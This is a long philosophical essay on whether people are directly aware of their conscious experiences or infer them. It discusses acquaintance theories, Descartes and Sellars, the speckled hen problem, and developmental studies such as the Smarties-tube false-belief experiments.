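# Is Conscious Experience Direct Awareness or Inference?

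## What it means for awareness to be direct or inferred

Conscious experience is what it is like for someone to see, hear, feel or think something, such as the look of a red cup or the ache in a bad knee. People can usually tell what experience they are having, and they seem to do it without working anything out. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether that impression is correct. Some hold that a person is aware of the experience itself, with nothing in between. Others hold that people infer what they are experiencing from evidence and background assumptions, and that the result feels immediate only because they are unaware of the inference.

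The capacity in dispute is introspection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes as a means of learning about one's own current, or perhaps very recent, mental states. It must be a means that other people lack. A man who learns from a mirror that he looks angry has not introspected, because anyone in the room could have learned it the same way. Many philosophers add that introspection must be direct, but defining it that way would settle the dispute in advance. The answer matters because philosophers have often looked to introspection as a possible foundation for other knowledge, and researchers who study consciousness depend heavily on people's introspective reports.

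### The cup, the experience and the reason

Suppose a host offers a guest two cups, one red and one blue. The guest sees the red cup, has an experience of red, takes the cup, and says they chose it because of its colour. The guest seems to be aware of a cup, an experience, and a reason for choosing. The cup is an object in the world that anyone can look at. The experience is a state of the guest. The reason is whatever led the guest to choose the red cup over the blue one, and it may not be the reason the guest gives.

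Take the cup first. David Hume held that only appearances are ever directly present to the mind. If so, seeing a cup is a little like discovering a burglary from a broken window and a gap where the television stood, a comparison that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* (2016) uses for views of this kind. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, defends the opposite position. For Pryor, an experience that represents a red cup gives the guest some justification for believing that a red cup is there, and the guest gets this justification simply by having the experience. The guest needn't notice the experience or use it as a premise. (Further evidence, such as the discovery of a red lamp overhead, can still undermine the belief.)

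The guest's awareness of the experience could also be direct or inferred. Some philosophers propose that it is direct, through a relation called acquaintance, in which a person is aware of an experience without any intermediary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection*, the American philosopher Fred Dretske argued that it is inferred, partly because a person who tries to attend to an experience of a red thing seems to find only the red thing. On his account, the guest sees that the cup is red and infers from this what experience he or she is having.

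Pryor thinks that people's beliefs about why they act ordinarily rest on no evidence, even though those beliefs can be wrong. The guest might like red and also find the red cup closer, and be mistaken about which of these led to the choice. On the alternative view, the guest works out a likely explanation much as an onlooker would.

These answers can be combined more or less freely. Bertrand Russell thought that people are acquainted with their own present experiences but only indirectly aware of tables and cups. Dretske's view is nearly the opposite, since the inference he describes starts from awareness of the cup. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people lack access to the causes of their own behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, they still allowed that people know their current sensations with "near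 certainty". Accepting both Dretske's view of experience and Pryor's view of reasons would be unusual but not contradictory.

People might be aware of some mental states directly and of others by inference, so even a convincing demonstration that they infer their reasons would not show that they infer their experience of red without a further argument connecting the two.

### Four meanings of "immediate"

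People who call awareness of experience immediate may mean any of the following:

- There is no delay. The host asks what colour the guest sees, and the answer comes at once.
- There are no causal steps in between. No event or process lies between the awareness and the thing the guest is aware of.
- The guest relies on no evidence. The awareness does not rest on awareness of something else.
- The guest feels no inference. Nothing that goes through the guest's mind seems like reasoning from premises.

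In one of Pryor's examples, a belief is direct in some of these senses but not in others. A driver glances at the fuel gauge, sees the needle at "E", and immediately believes that the tank is empty, without feeling any inference. But the driver's justification depends on what the gauge reads and on some background knowledge about cars and gauges. So the speed and ease of forming a belief are weak grounds for thinking that it relies on no evidence.

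Awareness can also be called direct when no causal steps separate it from its object. Seeing a table is not direct in this sense. As Gertler (2012) explains in *Renewed Acquaintance*, light reflects off the table, strikes the retina and causes a visual experience. Gertler thinks that some judgments about experience are more direct. When a person attends to a pain and judges "I am experiencing pain", the pain itself can supply part of the content of the judgment, and the two are then connected by more than cause and effect. Philosophers who compare introspection to an inner sense disagree. David Armstrong, for example, described it as one part of the brain scanning another, which is a causal process.

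Armstrong's scanner involves causal steps but possibly no evidence. If it produced the belief "I am experiencing red" whenever the guest had that experience, the guest would not be relying on awareness of anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) makes the same distinction, calling awareness "metaphysically direct" if nothing mediates it and "epistemically direct" if it does not rely on awareness of something else. Awareness of last night's rain, gained from a wet pavement, is direct in neither sense.

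Nearly everyone grants that our awareness of experience feels as if it involves no inference, and both sides have to explain this felt immediacy. Cassam (2011), in *Knowing What You Believe*, says that knowledge is psychologically immediate only if the person did not acquire it by conscious reasoning, and epistemically immediate only if its justification does not come, even in part, from justification for other supporting propositions. Someone who can say straight off what they believe has shown psychological immediacy, but Cassam points out that this does not establish epistemic immediacy. Cassam is writing about beliefs, but the same point applies to the experience of red.

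The dispute about experience is mainly a dispute about evidence. Awareness is direct, in the sense that matters, if it does not rest on evidence about, or a representation of, anything else. This has a consequence that is easy to miss. Pryor stresses that immediate justification concerns where the justification comes from, and implies nothing about how strong it is. Direct awareness could therefore go wrong, and an experiment that catches people in a mistake about their experience has not yet caught them inferring. Better evidence would come from changing the cues available to people and finding that their descriptions of an experience change too, while the experience stays the same. (How anyone would establish that last part is a real difficulty.)

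### Unconscious inference

Some inference is conscious reasoning. For example, a guest wondering why they made a choice might think, "I nearly always take the red one, so it must have been the colour", and could state the premises if the host asked. The inferential view of experience requires inference from premises the person cannot state.

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz gave the classic account of perception as inference in *The Facts of Perception*, an address of 1878. In a textbook inference, a general rule and a particular case lead to a conclusion. Helmholtz thought that in perception, past experience serves as the general rule and a new sense impression supplies the particular case. We forget the individual experiences but retain the regularity we learned from them. Someone who has handled many solid objects, for example, receives a new pattern of light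 and sees a cup within reach. Helmholtz compared this to knowing a native language. A child learns what words mean only from examples of their use, and as an adult understands them without effort and without knowing which examples they learned from. Helmholtz had called such processes "unconscious inferences", but by 1878 he was avoiding the phrase because Schopenhauer and his followers used it for an idea he thought obscure and unjustified.

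If Helmholtz was right, the fact that we don't feel ourselves reasoning is only weak evidence that no inference took place. Philosophers who describe perception as non-inferential mostly accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perception, they usually mean only that perceivers do not deliberately base what they believe on other beliefs, which is compatible with unconscious inference.

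Helmholtz, however, was explaining awareness of objects. In his theory, sensations are the signs from which people learn about the world, and he did not treat them as inferred from other signs. The claim that the guest infers the experience of red, as well as the cup, goes further than his theory. Some recent theorists do make that claim, with models in which the brain weighs signals against prior expectations.

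### Why processing is not enough

An inference requires something that serves as evidence, something that serves as a background assumption, and a conclusion that depends on both. There are many stages of neural activity between the light reaching the guest's eye and the word "red", but these causal steps alone aren't enough to make the guest's awareness inferential. A heartbeat also involves causal steps, and it isn't an inference.

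In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz and Ewald Hering disagreed about whether inference explains why a person sees a single scene when the two eyes receive slightly different images. Helmholtz thought that children learn to make the necessary inferences unconsciously. Hering attributed single vision to an inborn capacity, which may need time to mature but works as automatically as the heart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz*, the two men did not disagree about the experimental results. Both accepted that a great deal of processing goes on, but they disagreed about what kind of processing it was.

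Helmholtz had a better example for his purposes. Someone who touches a table with two fingers and feels a grain of sand under each supposes there are two grains. If the fingers are pressed together with one grain between them, the same two nerves may deliver the same sensations, but the person supposes there is one grain. The difference comes from knowing where the fingers are. We would expect this from inference, since the same evidence can support different conclusions given different background information. I don't think the example is decisive against Hering, though, because an inborn mechanism could also combine signals from the skin with signals about posture.

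The philosopher Hamlyn complained that Helmholtz drew too simple a division between sensation and intellectual processes. If these are the only two categories, anything beyond raw stimulation counts as intellectual, and all processing looks like inference.

Suppose the visual system infers the colour of a cup from the light reaching the eye and an assumption about the lighting. That inference would help produce a person's experience of red, but the person might still be directly aware of the experience. The claim that experiences arise through inference therefore needs different evidence from the claim that people know about their experiences through inference, though evidence for the first is often counted as support for the second.

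### From experience to report

An experimenter can't observe another person's experience of red, only what the person says or does, such as pressing a button, making a choice or moving their eyes. Brain scans don't remove this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-knowledge points out, a scan can identify pain only because researchers have already matched scans with what people said they felt.

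Suppose the red cup had a thin white line round the rim, in plain view, but the guest doesn't mention it when the host later asks about the cup. The guest may not have experienced the line, may have experienced it without noticing it, or may have noticed it and then forgotten. William James observed in 1890 that even writers who trusted the immediate apprehension of a conscious state had to admit that memory of it a moment later is fallible. The guest may also remember the line but keep quiet out of politeness or because it seemed too trivial to mention.

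Experimenters can narrow down why a person reports no experience. Asking sooner gives people less time to forget, and a direct question or a small reward for accuracy gives them a reason to speak. Failures to notice are harder to rule out. Armstrong described a truck driver who, late at night, "comes to" and realises that he has been driving for some time without being aware of what he was doing. He steered well enough, so he was taking in the road. His testimony afterwards would be the same whether he had experiences that he failed to notice or had none.

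The guest could also say "I'm having an experience of red" just from knowing that the cup is red. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suspects that this is common, and that people's judgments about their experience largely follow their judgments about the world. If he is right, even an accurate report is poor evidence that the person was directly aware of anything inner. Schwitzgebel once examined a set of experience reports in detail with the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who is more hopeful about introspection, and afterward they still disagreed about how far to trust the reports.

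## The case that we are directly aware of our experience

Reports alone cannot show whether we are directly aware of our experience, so defenders of this view have relied mainly on philosophical argument. In 1641 René Descartes imagined that an evil demon was deceiving him about the whole external world. He reasoned that he might then be wrong about everything he thought he was seeing and feeling, but not about how things seemed to him. "I certainly seem to see, to hear, and to be warmed," he wrote. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this passage as the usual source for the idea that people cannot be wrong about their own minds.

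### Acquaintance

Most later versions of the view start from Bertrand Russell. In 1912 he wrote that we have acquaintance with whatever we are directly aware of, "without the intermediary of any process of inference or any knowledge of truths". He contrasted this with knowledge by description. For example, nobody alive today has met Jack the Ripper, so we can think of him only as whoever committed certain murders in London in 1888.

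According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description*, being acquainted with something, unlike thinking about it, involves no judgment or concepts and requires that the thing exist. People can't be acquainted with something that doesn't exist, just as they can't kick a ball that isn't there.

Defenders usually say that acquaintance is too basic to define, which critics find unsatisfying. The philosopher Richard Fumerton offers an example instead. Someone in pain becomes absorbed in a conversation and stops noticing the pain until the conversation ends. If the pain was there all along, acquaintance is the relation to the pain that the person lost and then regained. Laurence BonJour, another defender, thinks that nobody can be in pain without being aware of it, and that the person only stopped paying attention to it.

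A person can be acquainted with a pain without knowing any truth about it. Gertler thinks that some judgments about experience turn acquaintance into knowledge, and sets three conditions for them. The judgment must be linked to the experience by more than causation. Its justification must depend only on the person's conscious states at the time. And it must be more strongly justified than any empirical judgment that fails the first two conditions. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, Chalmers (2003) proposes a similar account of how the link could work. A person attends to the quality of an experience and forms a concept based wholly on that quality, so that the quality itself becomes part of the thought.

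### Kriegel on inner awareness

In *What is Inner Awareness?*, Uriah Kriegel argues for direct awareness using an exercise from the researcher Claire Petitmengin. A person closes their eyes, spells the word "elephant" in their head, and then answers questions about it, such as whether they used sounds or written letters and what colour the letters were. Kriegel reports that his letters were pinkish-white on an almost black background, and that he trailed off around the H. He did not feel infallible as he answered, but he did not feel that he was making the answers up either.

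Anyone else who wanted to know the colour of the letters Kriegel imagines would need evidence. In *A New Perceptual Theory of Introspection*, he lists six kinds: what he says, what he does, changes in his body, scans of his brain, clues in the room, and testimony from someone who has one of the other five. Kriegel himself needs none of these, and he thinks the best explanation is that he is directly aware of the imagery. He also thinks the case is a problem for Dretske's view that we learn about our experiences by being aware of outer objects. Imagined letters, unlike a cup, do not exist apart from the imagining.

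This argument gives good reason to think that Kriegel has a source of information that other people lack. It gives weaker reason to think that the source involves no inference, because all six kinds of evidence are available to other people and the list leaves out private evidence, such as traces in memory or expectations about how letters look. Kriegel also counts awareness of an experience as direct if it does not come through awareness of something else. Awareness produced by unconscious inference from signals the person is not aware of would therefore count as direct, even though it would rest on evidence.

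Kriegel also holds a stronger view, that every conscious experience includes an awareness of itself. He compares this inner awareness to listening to a jazz band. During the saxophone solo, a listener attends to the saxophone but still hears the piano and the bass at the edge of attention. Inner awareness is usually at the edge too, and introspection consists in bringing it to the centre. When someone looks at a blue sky, the experience has a bluish quality, and it also has that quality *for them*. Kriegel thinks this "for them" aspect consists in the experience representing itself as occurring now, in this person. Giustina, in *Acquaintance and the Qualitative Character of Conscious Intentional States*, keeps the idea that such awareness explains consciousness but replaces self-representation with acquaintance.

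If either of them is right, we never have to search for an experience to introspect it, because we are aware of it from the start. But the elephant exercise doesn't establish this, and Kriegel says it would work even if his stronger view were false. Armstrong's truck driver may be a counterexample to the stronger view, though a defender can reply that the driver was aware of his experiences at the edge of attention and then forgot.

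### The argument from certainty

Descartes's thought can be turned into an argument about the guest who sees a red cup:

1. The guest can doubt that there is a red cup, since this might be a dream.
2. The guest cannot doubt that something looks red.
3. If the guest's awareness of its looking red rested on evidence, the guest could doubt that too, because evidence can mislead.
4. So this awareness does not rest on evidence.

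Russell used doubt as a test in much this way. He thought that if a person can doubt that something exists, they are not acquainted with it.

The second premise runs together several ideas that philosophers now separate. A belief is infallible if it cannot be false, indubitable if the person who holds it can have no grounds for rejecting it, and incorrigible if nobody else can have grounds for correcting it. Philosophers and psychologists now almost all reject the claim that introspective beliefs are infallible. In one well-known case, a blindfolded student at a fraternity initiation expects a razor to cut his throat. Someone touches his throat with an icicle, and he cries out, apparently believing that he is in pain. Paul Churchland imagined a captured spy whose torturers press a hot iron to his back nineteen times and then switch to an ice cube. Churchland expects that the spy would mistake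 the cold for pain, at least at first. (These are imagined cases, and someone could insist that the expectation would produce real pain.)

The third premise seems weaker still. Someone who doesn't know they are relying on evidence can't ask whether any particular piece of it is misleading, and so may find the conclusion impossible to doubt. This inability is a fact about the person's psychology, and a hidden inference could produce it.

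Gertler has a better version, which does not require certainty. Suppose the guest learns that a drug may be causing their experiences. They lose much of their reason to believe in the cup, but keep their reason to believe that they are having an experience of red, since it doesn't matter what caused it. An inferential account has to explain this difference. But expectation might have shaped the guest's belief about the experience, as it did the student's. Gertler answers that some judgments about experience are free of that influence, though whether there are any is close to the original question.

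### The argument from the regress

Inferences have to start somewhere. Philosophers who believe that knowledge has foundations build an argument on this, and it can be extended to experience:

1. An inferred belief has justification only if the beliefs behind it do.
2. Tracing these beliefs back, we find that the chain goes on for ever, circles round to where it began, stops at a belief with no justification, or stops at a belief whose justification does not come from other beliefs.
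3. The first three possibilities leave the original belief without justification.
4. So if any belief has justification, some beliefs have it without inference.
5. The best candidates are beliefs about one's own present experience.

Some philosophers don't accept the third step because they think beliefs can support one another without a foundation. The fifth step doesn't follow from the first four. If Pryor is right about perception, for example, the chain could stop at the guest's belief that there is a red cup.

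The regress argument is also about justification, and it shows at most that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs. An unconscious inference can start from something that is not a belief, such as nerve signals the person knows nothing about. Someone who thinks we infer our experiences can therefore agree that every inference has an uninferred starting point, and place that starting point outside awareness.

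### Sellars's objection

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea of a foundation that is simply "given" in experience, calling it a myth. Philosophers usually put his objection as a dilemma, in a form that BonJour developed in 1978 and 1985. If the guest's awareness of the experience already involves classifying it as red, it can support the belief "I am experiencing red". But a classification can be right or wrong, so it needs justification itself, and the regress continues. If the awareness involves no classification, it needs no justification, but then it is hard to see how it could give the guest a reason to believe one thing rather than another.

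Defenders, who now include BonJour after he changed his mind, mostly accept that this awareness is without concepts and try to explain how it could still support a belief. It isn't enough for the person to be acquainted with the fact that makes the belief true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has a ten-sided figure in their visual field and believes that it has ten sides, but only as a lucky guess. For a belief that one is in pain, Fumerton therefore requires acquaintance with the pain, the thought that one is in pain, and the fit between the two. BonJour's version is similar, but he treats recognising the fit as a kind of judgment. That judgment may need its own justification, which threatens to restart the regress. Fumerton avoids the problem by making awareness of the fit nonconceptual too, though it is not obvious that anyone is ever aware of such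 a fit.

Gertler and Chalmers take the other route described earlier, on which the experience is itself part of the judgment. The judgment is roughly "I am experiencing *this*", which can hardly be wrong but may contain almost no information. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who says "But I know how tall I am!" and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it. The man has indicated the right height, but he hasn't shown that he knows what it is. Ernest Sosa argues that really grasping what a pinch feels like requires being able to tell pinches from other sensations in a suitable range of circumstances, and that this ability is not itself a conscious state. Gertler agrees that anyone who knows the feeling will have the ability, but thinks we can recognise pinches because we know what they feel like.

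That is plausible about pinches, and it may show that "this" isn't empty. It is harder to defend "red" in the same way, because calling an experience red groups it with earlier ones, which takes memory and a standard of similarity. Terence Horgan and Kriegel describe an especially pure way of thinking about an experience, which excludes even how the person classifies such experiences on other occasions. Chalmers suggests that the concepts we keep after an experience has ended depend partly on dispositions to recognise the quality again. So one could hold that the guest is directly aware of *this* and infers that it is red. The arguments so far don't rule this out, though few people on either side seem to have it in mind.

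### How an experience seems and how it is

A white cup can look red under a red lamp. It is harder to imagine a pain that seems to hurt but doesn't. Many defenders of direct awareness start from this contrast:

1. How an experience seems to a person is simply what it is like for that person.
2. So an experience cannot seem one way and be another.
3. When awareness of a thing rests on evidence, the thing can be different from how it seems.
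4. So awareness of experience does not rest on evidence.

Schwitzgebel's objection is that "seems" has two meanings. It can refer to how the experience feels, and then the first premise is true but trivial. It can also refer to what the person is inclined to believe about the experience. The argument needs the second meaning to reach a conclusion about judgments, and on that meaning people can clearly go wrong. (Illusionists, who think that experience lacks the special qualities it seems to have, would reject the argument for further reasons.)

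Gertler accepts the distinction but claims only that the two kinds of seeming sometimes coincide. To make them coincide, Gertler suggests pinching yourself gently and attending to the feeling, while being as cautious as you can without giving up belief altogether. You may then be able to set aside the thought that your fingers caused the sensation, and find that what remains depends only on how the pinch feels. Gertler tries this and finds it nearly impossible to doubt that the experience has the quality it seems to have. This quality also does not seem to depend on any assumption that Gertler could suspend.

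The last few words are the problem, because a person can suspend only the assumptions they can notice. If the brain relies on fixed assumptions to work out what someone is experiencing, no amount of caution will switch them off, and the pinch will seem just as certain.

Kriegel closes the gap differently. He holds that what an experience is like consists in how it appears to the inner awareness built into it, so this inner awareness cannot be mistaken. This conclusion depends on his theory of consciousness, and it covers only the built-in awareness. Someone who attends to their feelings can still have the impression that they are irritable when they are really frustrated and anxious.

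### The speckled hen

Gilbert Ryle put a troublesome example to A. J. Ayer. A person who glances at a speckled hen in good light seems to see many speckles but can't say how many. Roderick Chisholm discussed the case in 1942. He wrote that the real difficulty is that "we are unable to make a reliable judgment about what we do notice", not that some speckles go unnoticed (quoted in Futility Closet's *Certainty*, 2024).

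Suppose that someone sees 48 speckles and correctly guesses the number. If they are acquainted with the whole of their visual experience, they are acquainted with an experience of 48 speckles, which is exactly what makes their belief true. But they don't know that there are 48, because they only guessed. So acquaintance with an experience is not enough for knowledge of it, and Sosa and others have used the example to argue this against modern defenders of acquaintance.

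The simplest reply is that nobody is acquainted with every aspect of an experience. A person can be aware that a car is dark without being aware of its exact shade, and might likewise be acquainted with the look of many speckles but not with the look of 48. BonJour and Chalmers say instead that we are aware of the whole experience but attend to only some of its features, and that knowledge requires attention. Richard Feldman thinks most of us lack the right concept. We can recognise three spots by how they look, but we think of 48 only as a number we would reach by counting. Gertler compares the speckled hen to a mathematical problem that is too complex for us to solve, since failing to solve such a problem does not show that we fail at easy ones.

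Some philosophers question whether the experience of seeing a speckled hen contains a definite number of speckles. Munton, in *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, argues that vision often picks up general features without the specific ones, so a person can see that there are many speckles although nothing in the experience determines how many. Nanay (2009) thinks that we see each speckle in some cases but not in others. Fantl and Howell (2003), in *Sensations, Swatches, and Speckled Hens*, conclude that the example counts only against certainty about introspective reports, but doesn't show that the sensations they describe aren't real.

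These replies keep the acquaintance view from being refuted, but they raise the question of what acquaintance contributes to introspective knowledge. In Feldman's example, a person may be equally acquainted with an array of three spots and an array of 48. The difference is that they can reliably recognise only the first number at a glance, and Sosa thinks introspective knowledge depends on abilities of this kind. A defender who appeals to attention has to explain why attending to the whole array doesn't reveal the number.

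Giustina, in *Introspective Acquaintance*, points out that attending to an experience may change it, and thinks that existing theories of acquaintance fail to explain this. Gertler responds that a person can still know the changed experience, which is the one they are having when they make the judgment. Others doubt that we can attend to experience in the required way. The Brains Blog's *Introspective Attention* discusses a challenge from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who asked readers to look at a tree and try to attend to features of the visual experience itself, and predicted that they would fail.

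### How much defenders have to claim

Gertler claims only that *some* introspective knowledge comes from acquaintance. This would be true even if people had such knowledge rarely and only of simple sensations, such as a pinch, and even if some people never had any. Gertler points out that counterexamples cannot refute a claim of this form.

Kriegel likewise says that direct awareness does not rule out error. His letters may have been bluish when he thought they were pink. In *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener*, Schwitzgebel reports that Kriegel compares introspection to the human sense of smell, which tells us something about our surroundings but not much. Schwitzgebel suspects that even this comparison overrates introspection.

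Some defenders also accept that a causal process can come between awareness and its object. Macdonald (2014), in *In My 'Mind's Eye'*, describes driving home after a job interview and suddenly realising that she has been going over it in her mind. The earlier thoughts and the realisation seem to be separate states, and the thoughts seem to cause the realisation by catching her attention. Macdonald thinks she learns of these thoughts without inferring them from anything else she is conscious of, but that she could still misidentify what they were about. She is writing about thought, but a defender could say the same about sensations.

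So the guest could be directly aware of the red and still be wrong about why they chose the red cup, whether they generally prefer red, or how many white spots they seemed to see on the cup. Even the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who argues that we learn about our beliefs and desires by applying a theory, allows that we have "genuinely direct and special access" to some first-person evidence.

But a claim that is compatible with so many errors is also hard to support. The accuracy of people's reports can't support it, since an inference can be accurate too. So defenders rely heavily on cases like the pinch.

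## How a self-interpretation could feel immediate

Defenders of direct awareness rely on moments such as the pinch, when a person attends to a feeling and seems to infer nothing. Their opponents reply that people would have the same impression if they interpreted themselves too quickly and easily to notice. Gopnik (1993), in *How we know our minds*, argued for this from young children's mistakes about their own recent beliefs.

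### The Smarties tube

An experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a British sweet, and asks what is in it. The child says "Smarties". The experimenter opens the tube to show that it holds pencils, closes it, and asks what the child first thought was inside. About 70% of three-year-olds answer "pencils", less than ten seconds after saying "Smarties" (Barreau and Morton, 1999, *Pulling smarties out of a bag*). In one version, the children were given real Smarties to eat during the experiment, and some claimed while eating them that they had believed all along that the tube held pencils.

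Three-year-olds make much the same mistake about other people. In 1988 Gopnik and Janet Astington also asked children what another child, Nicky, would think was in a similar box without having looked inside. Those who got Nicky's belief wrong tended to get their own earlier belief wrong too. Most children start to answer both questions correctly at about four. Gopnik and her colleagues found related errors about other mental states. Between 30% and 40% of three-year-olds who said they were hungry before a snack denied afterwards that they had been hungry. Many who had been told what was in a drawer said that they had seen it.

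Gopnik's explanation is that children's theory of the mind changes at around this age. Four-year-olds understand that a belief represents the world and can misrepresent it. Younger children don't yet understand this, so they cannot attribute a false belief to anyone, including themselves. If children knew their own beliefs simply by looking inward, a poor theory should lead them to make mistakes about Nicky but not about themselves.

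### Expertise

Adults don't feel that they are applying a theory when they say what they believe or want. Gopnik compares this with expertise. A beginner at chess traces the diagonal to work out that a bishop threatens a rook, while a strong player looks at the board and sees the threat. The strong player is relying on knowledge that took years to acquire, but it feels like seeing. Adults have had even more practice at working out what people think, including themselves, so their self-interpretations could feel immediate too.

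The argument can be set out like this:

1. People learn a theory of how minds work and apply it to themselves as well as to others.
2. With practice, they come to apply it quickly and unconsciously.
3. Quick, unconscious inference feels like perception.
4. So people's awareness of their own mental states feels direct, although they reach it by inference.

Only the first premise gives any reason to think that people infer their own mental states. Someone who rejects it can accept the other two and conclude merely that *if* people inferred their mental states, practice would make the result feel like perception. This weaker conclusion still matters, because it affects what anyone can learn from the feeling. An observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if one of them makes it more likely than the other does:

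odds on inference after noticing the feeling = odds before × (chance of the feeling if awareness is inferred ÷ chance of the feeling if awareness is direct)

If awareness would feel immediate whether it was direct or inferred, the fraction is about 1 and the odds stay the same. Felt immediacy is then evidence for neither view, and anyone who thinks that inference occurs needs other evidence for it.

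The fraction may not be exactly 1. Experts can often recover some of their evidence when asked. The birdwatcher can mention the pointed wings and the hovering, but a guest who says "I'm having an experience of red" has nothing comparable to offer. This favours directness only slightly, since Helmholtz's native speaker can't list the examples from which they learned a word either. Chess players also remember having to work things out, whereas nobody remembers having to work out that they wanted a biscuit. Gopnik could reply that we learn to interpret ourselves at an age we remember very little of.

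Some commentators on Gopnik's article thought that it confused a mental state with a theory of that state. A three-year-old who reports believing that there are pencils in the box may have direct access to that belief, but the child lacks the idea that a belief's content can fail to match the world. A child could be aware of a belief without understanding what beliefs are, just as people can feel hungry without a theory of hunger. This seems right, but Gopnik's thesis was about knowing that one's states are about something, not about whether three-year-olds feel anything. The objection does limit what the experiments can show about the guest's experience of red, because the guest could have that experience, and perhaps be aware of it, with a very poor theory of experience.

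### Whether the children forgot

The Smarties question is about the past, so the children may have forgotten what they believed. Gopnik and Astington tried to rule this out by showing children a toy house with an apple inside, replacing the apple with a doll, and checking that the children could say what had been there first. But children who remember an apple that really was in the house may still forget a mistaken guess about a tube, because the guess is less useful to remember once someone has opened the tube.

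Barreau and Morton think this is roughly what goes wrong. On their account, a young child can keep only a little information in mind at once, and "there are pencils in the tube" replaces "there are Smarties in the tube" before the child has stored the first belief in longer-term memory. An adult who lost the belief this way could reconstruct it by reasoning that anyone would expect Smarties in a Smarties tube. Three-year-olds apparently can't, so they answer from what they know now.

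To test this, Barreau and Morton gave 30 children, aged from three years and two months to four and a half, a chance to store the first belief. After a child had said "Smarties", the experimenter emptied the tube into a bag without letting the child see the contents, showed the child the empty tube, and put it away. The child then said that the bag contained Smarties, and the experimenter revealed that it contained marbles. Ten children answered correctly about what they had thought was in the bag and what was really in it, and 18 answered correctly about the tube. Both false beliefs were about the same hidden objects, and the experimenter asked about them in the same session, so a change in the children's theory of mind can't explain the difference. When the children came back a week later, 21 were right about the bag and 25 about the tube.

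At the first session, eight of the 30 children mistakenly said that they had thought there were marbles in the bag and that it really held Smarties. They evidently still had both answers but had attached them to the wrong questions. Earlier researchers had usually excluded such children because they considered them confused about reality.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. When children posted a picture of Smarties into a box before seeing the pencils, 86% later reported their first belief correctly. Posting a real Smartie helped much less, with 44% correct. Three-year-olds also seem to do as badly when asked what they *said* was in the tube. Words they spoke aloud a few seconds earlier are not a hidden mental state, so their difficulty can't be specific to introspection.

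The memory explanation is compatible with part of Gopnik's idea. Children who have forgotten an earlier belief answer from what they know now, without seeming to notice. But this finding is about how people fill gaps in memory, and it doesn't show that they need a theory to know what they currently believe.

Gopnik also relied on the similarity between children's answers about themselves and about others. In 2001 an analysis of more than 50 studies found no reliable difference between the two. *Growing out of your own mind* (Sobel, 2023) re-examined the question using 91 papers and datasets, and then data from 1,231 children whom Sobel's laboratory had tested with a crayon box full of birthday candles. Young three-year-olds did better on the question about their own earlier belief, and older four-year-olds did better on the question about someone else's. The effect is too small for most experiments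 to detect. When Sobel randomly sampled 100 children from each of two age groups in his data, fewer than a quarter of the samples showed it clearly.

This pattern is hard for both sides to explain. If children apply one theory to themselves and to others, it is unclear why they do better on one question at three and on the other at four. If they have privileged access to their own beliefs, the older children should not lose their advantage on the question about themselves. Sobel suggests that children have some early access to what they know, but that the question about themselves later becomes a memory question, because once they understand that they must give up the old belief, what they have just learned interferes with recalling it. A defender of Gopnik could say instead that the younger children had more evidence about themselves because they had just heard themselves say "crayons".

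### A monitor instead of a theory

The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich think Gopnik's account has a more basic problem. In *Reading One's Own Mind* (2004), they ask what evidence people are supposed to use when they apply their theory to themselves. It can't be only their behaviour, because a person sitting still can say what they are thinking about, what they want to do next and how they have just solved a sum, while an observer would have almost no behaviour to judge from.

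Gopnik suggested that people may also detect a vague inner activity, which she called "the Cartesian buzz". Nichols and Stich complain that they have no idea what this is, or how anyone could learn from it that they want to spend Christmas in Paris. A third possibility is that the theory draws on the beliefs and desires themselves. Nichols and Stich argue that the theory would then be unnecessary, because the information it was supposed to supply would already be there.

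Nichols and Stich propose a simple mechanism instead. Suppose a person's beliefs are representations stored so that they function as beliefs. To produce knowledge of a belief, a monitor copies the representation, puts it into the frame "I believe that ___", and stores the result as a further belief. If someone believes that the shop is shut, the monitor produces "I believe that the shop is shut". Similar copying would work for desires and intentions. Nichols and Stich think people are born with this mechanism and use it from early childhood, well before they have a mature theory of mind. People still need the theory to reason about their mental states, for instance to explain why they did something, and in that reasoning they can make mistakes about themselves just as they do about others.

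This kind of monitor also explains why awareness feels immediate. The person feels no inference because none takes place, although the process is still causal, as it is in Armstrong's scanner.

The Smarties error seems to count against this proposal, since a working monitor should have recorded "I believe that there are Smarties in the tube". Nichols and Stich reply that the child ends up with two conflicting beliefs about the past, a weak memory from the monitor and a wrong answer from the theory, and that the wrong answer usually wins. They admit that this assumption would be rather convenient without other support, and they cite an experiment by Tim German and Alan Leslie. In it, a child hid a biscuit and later looked for it in the wrong place because someone had moved it. Some children then watched a video of their own search, while others watched another child make the same mistake.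 Children who saw themselves were much more likely to say that the searcher had held a false belief. Reminding children of what happened should help if they have a memory of the belief to revive, but it is less clear why it should help if they are applying an inadequate theory in both cases.

Three-year-olds also report some of their own mental states well. In one task, they look at a drawing of a turtle that seems to be on its back from one side of a table and on its feet from the other. After changing seats, 75% could say how the turtle had looked to them before. In an earlier study, only 33% to 50% could say how it looked to the person opposite. Three-year-olds are also better at saying whether they know what is in a box than whether another child does. More than 80% remembered whether they had just imagined a blue dog or a red balloon, and nearly all remembered what they had pretended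 was in an empty glass.

Nichols and Stich compare the last two results with a study in which three-year-olds watched television characters sit on a bench and pretend to be on an aeroplane. 90% of the children failed to say that the characters were thinking about an aeroplane. Nichols and Stich acknowledge that the comparison is loose, and elsewhere they criticise Gopnik for comparing tasks that don't match. The turtle and box results are stronger evidence. Even so, a child may do better on their own case only because they have better evidence about it, which doesn't require a monitor.

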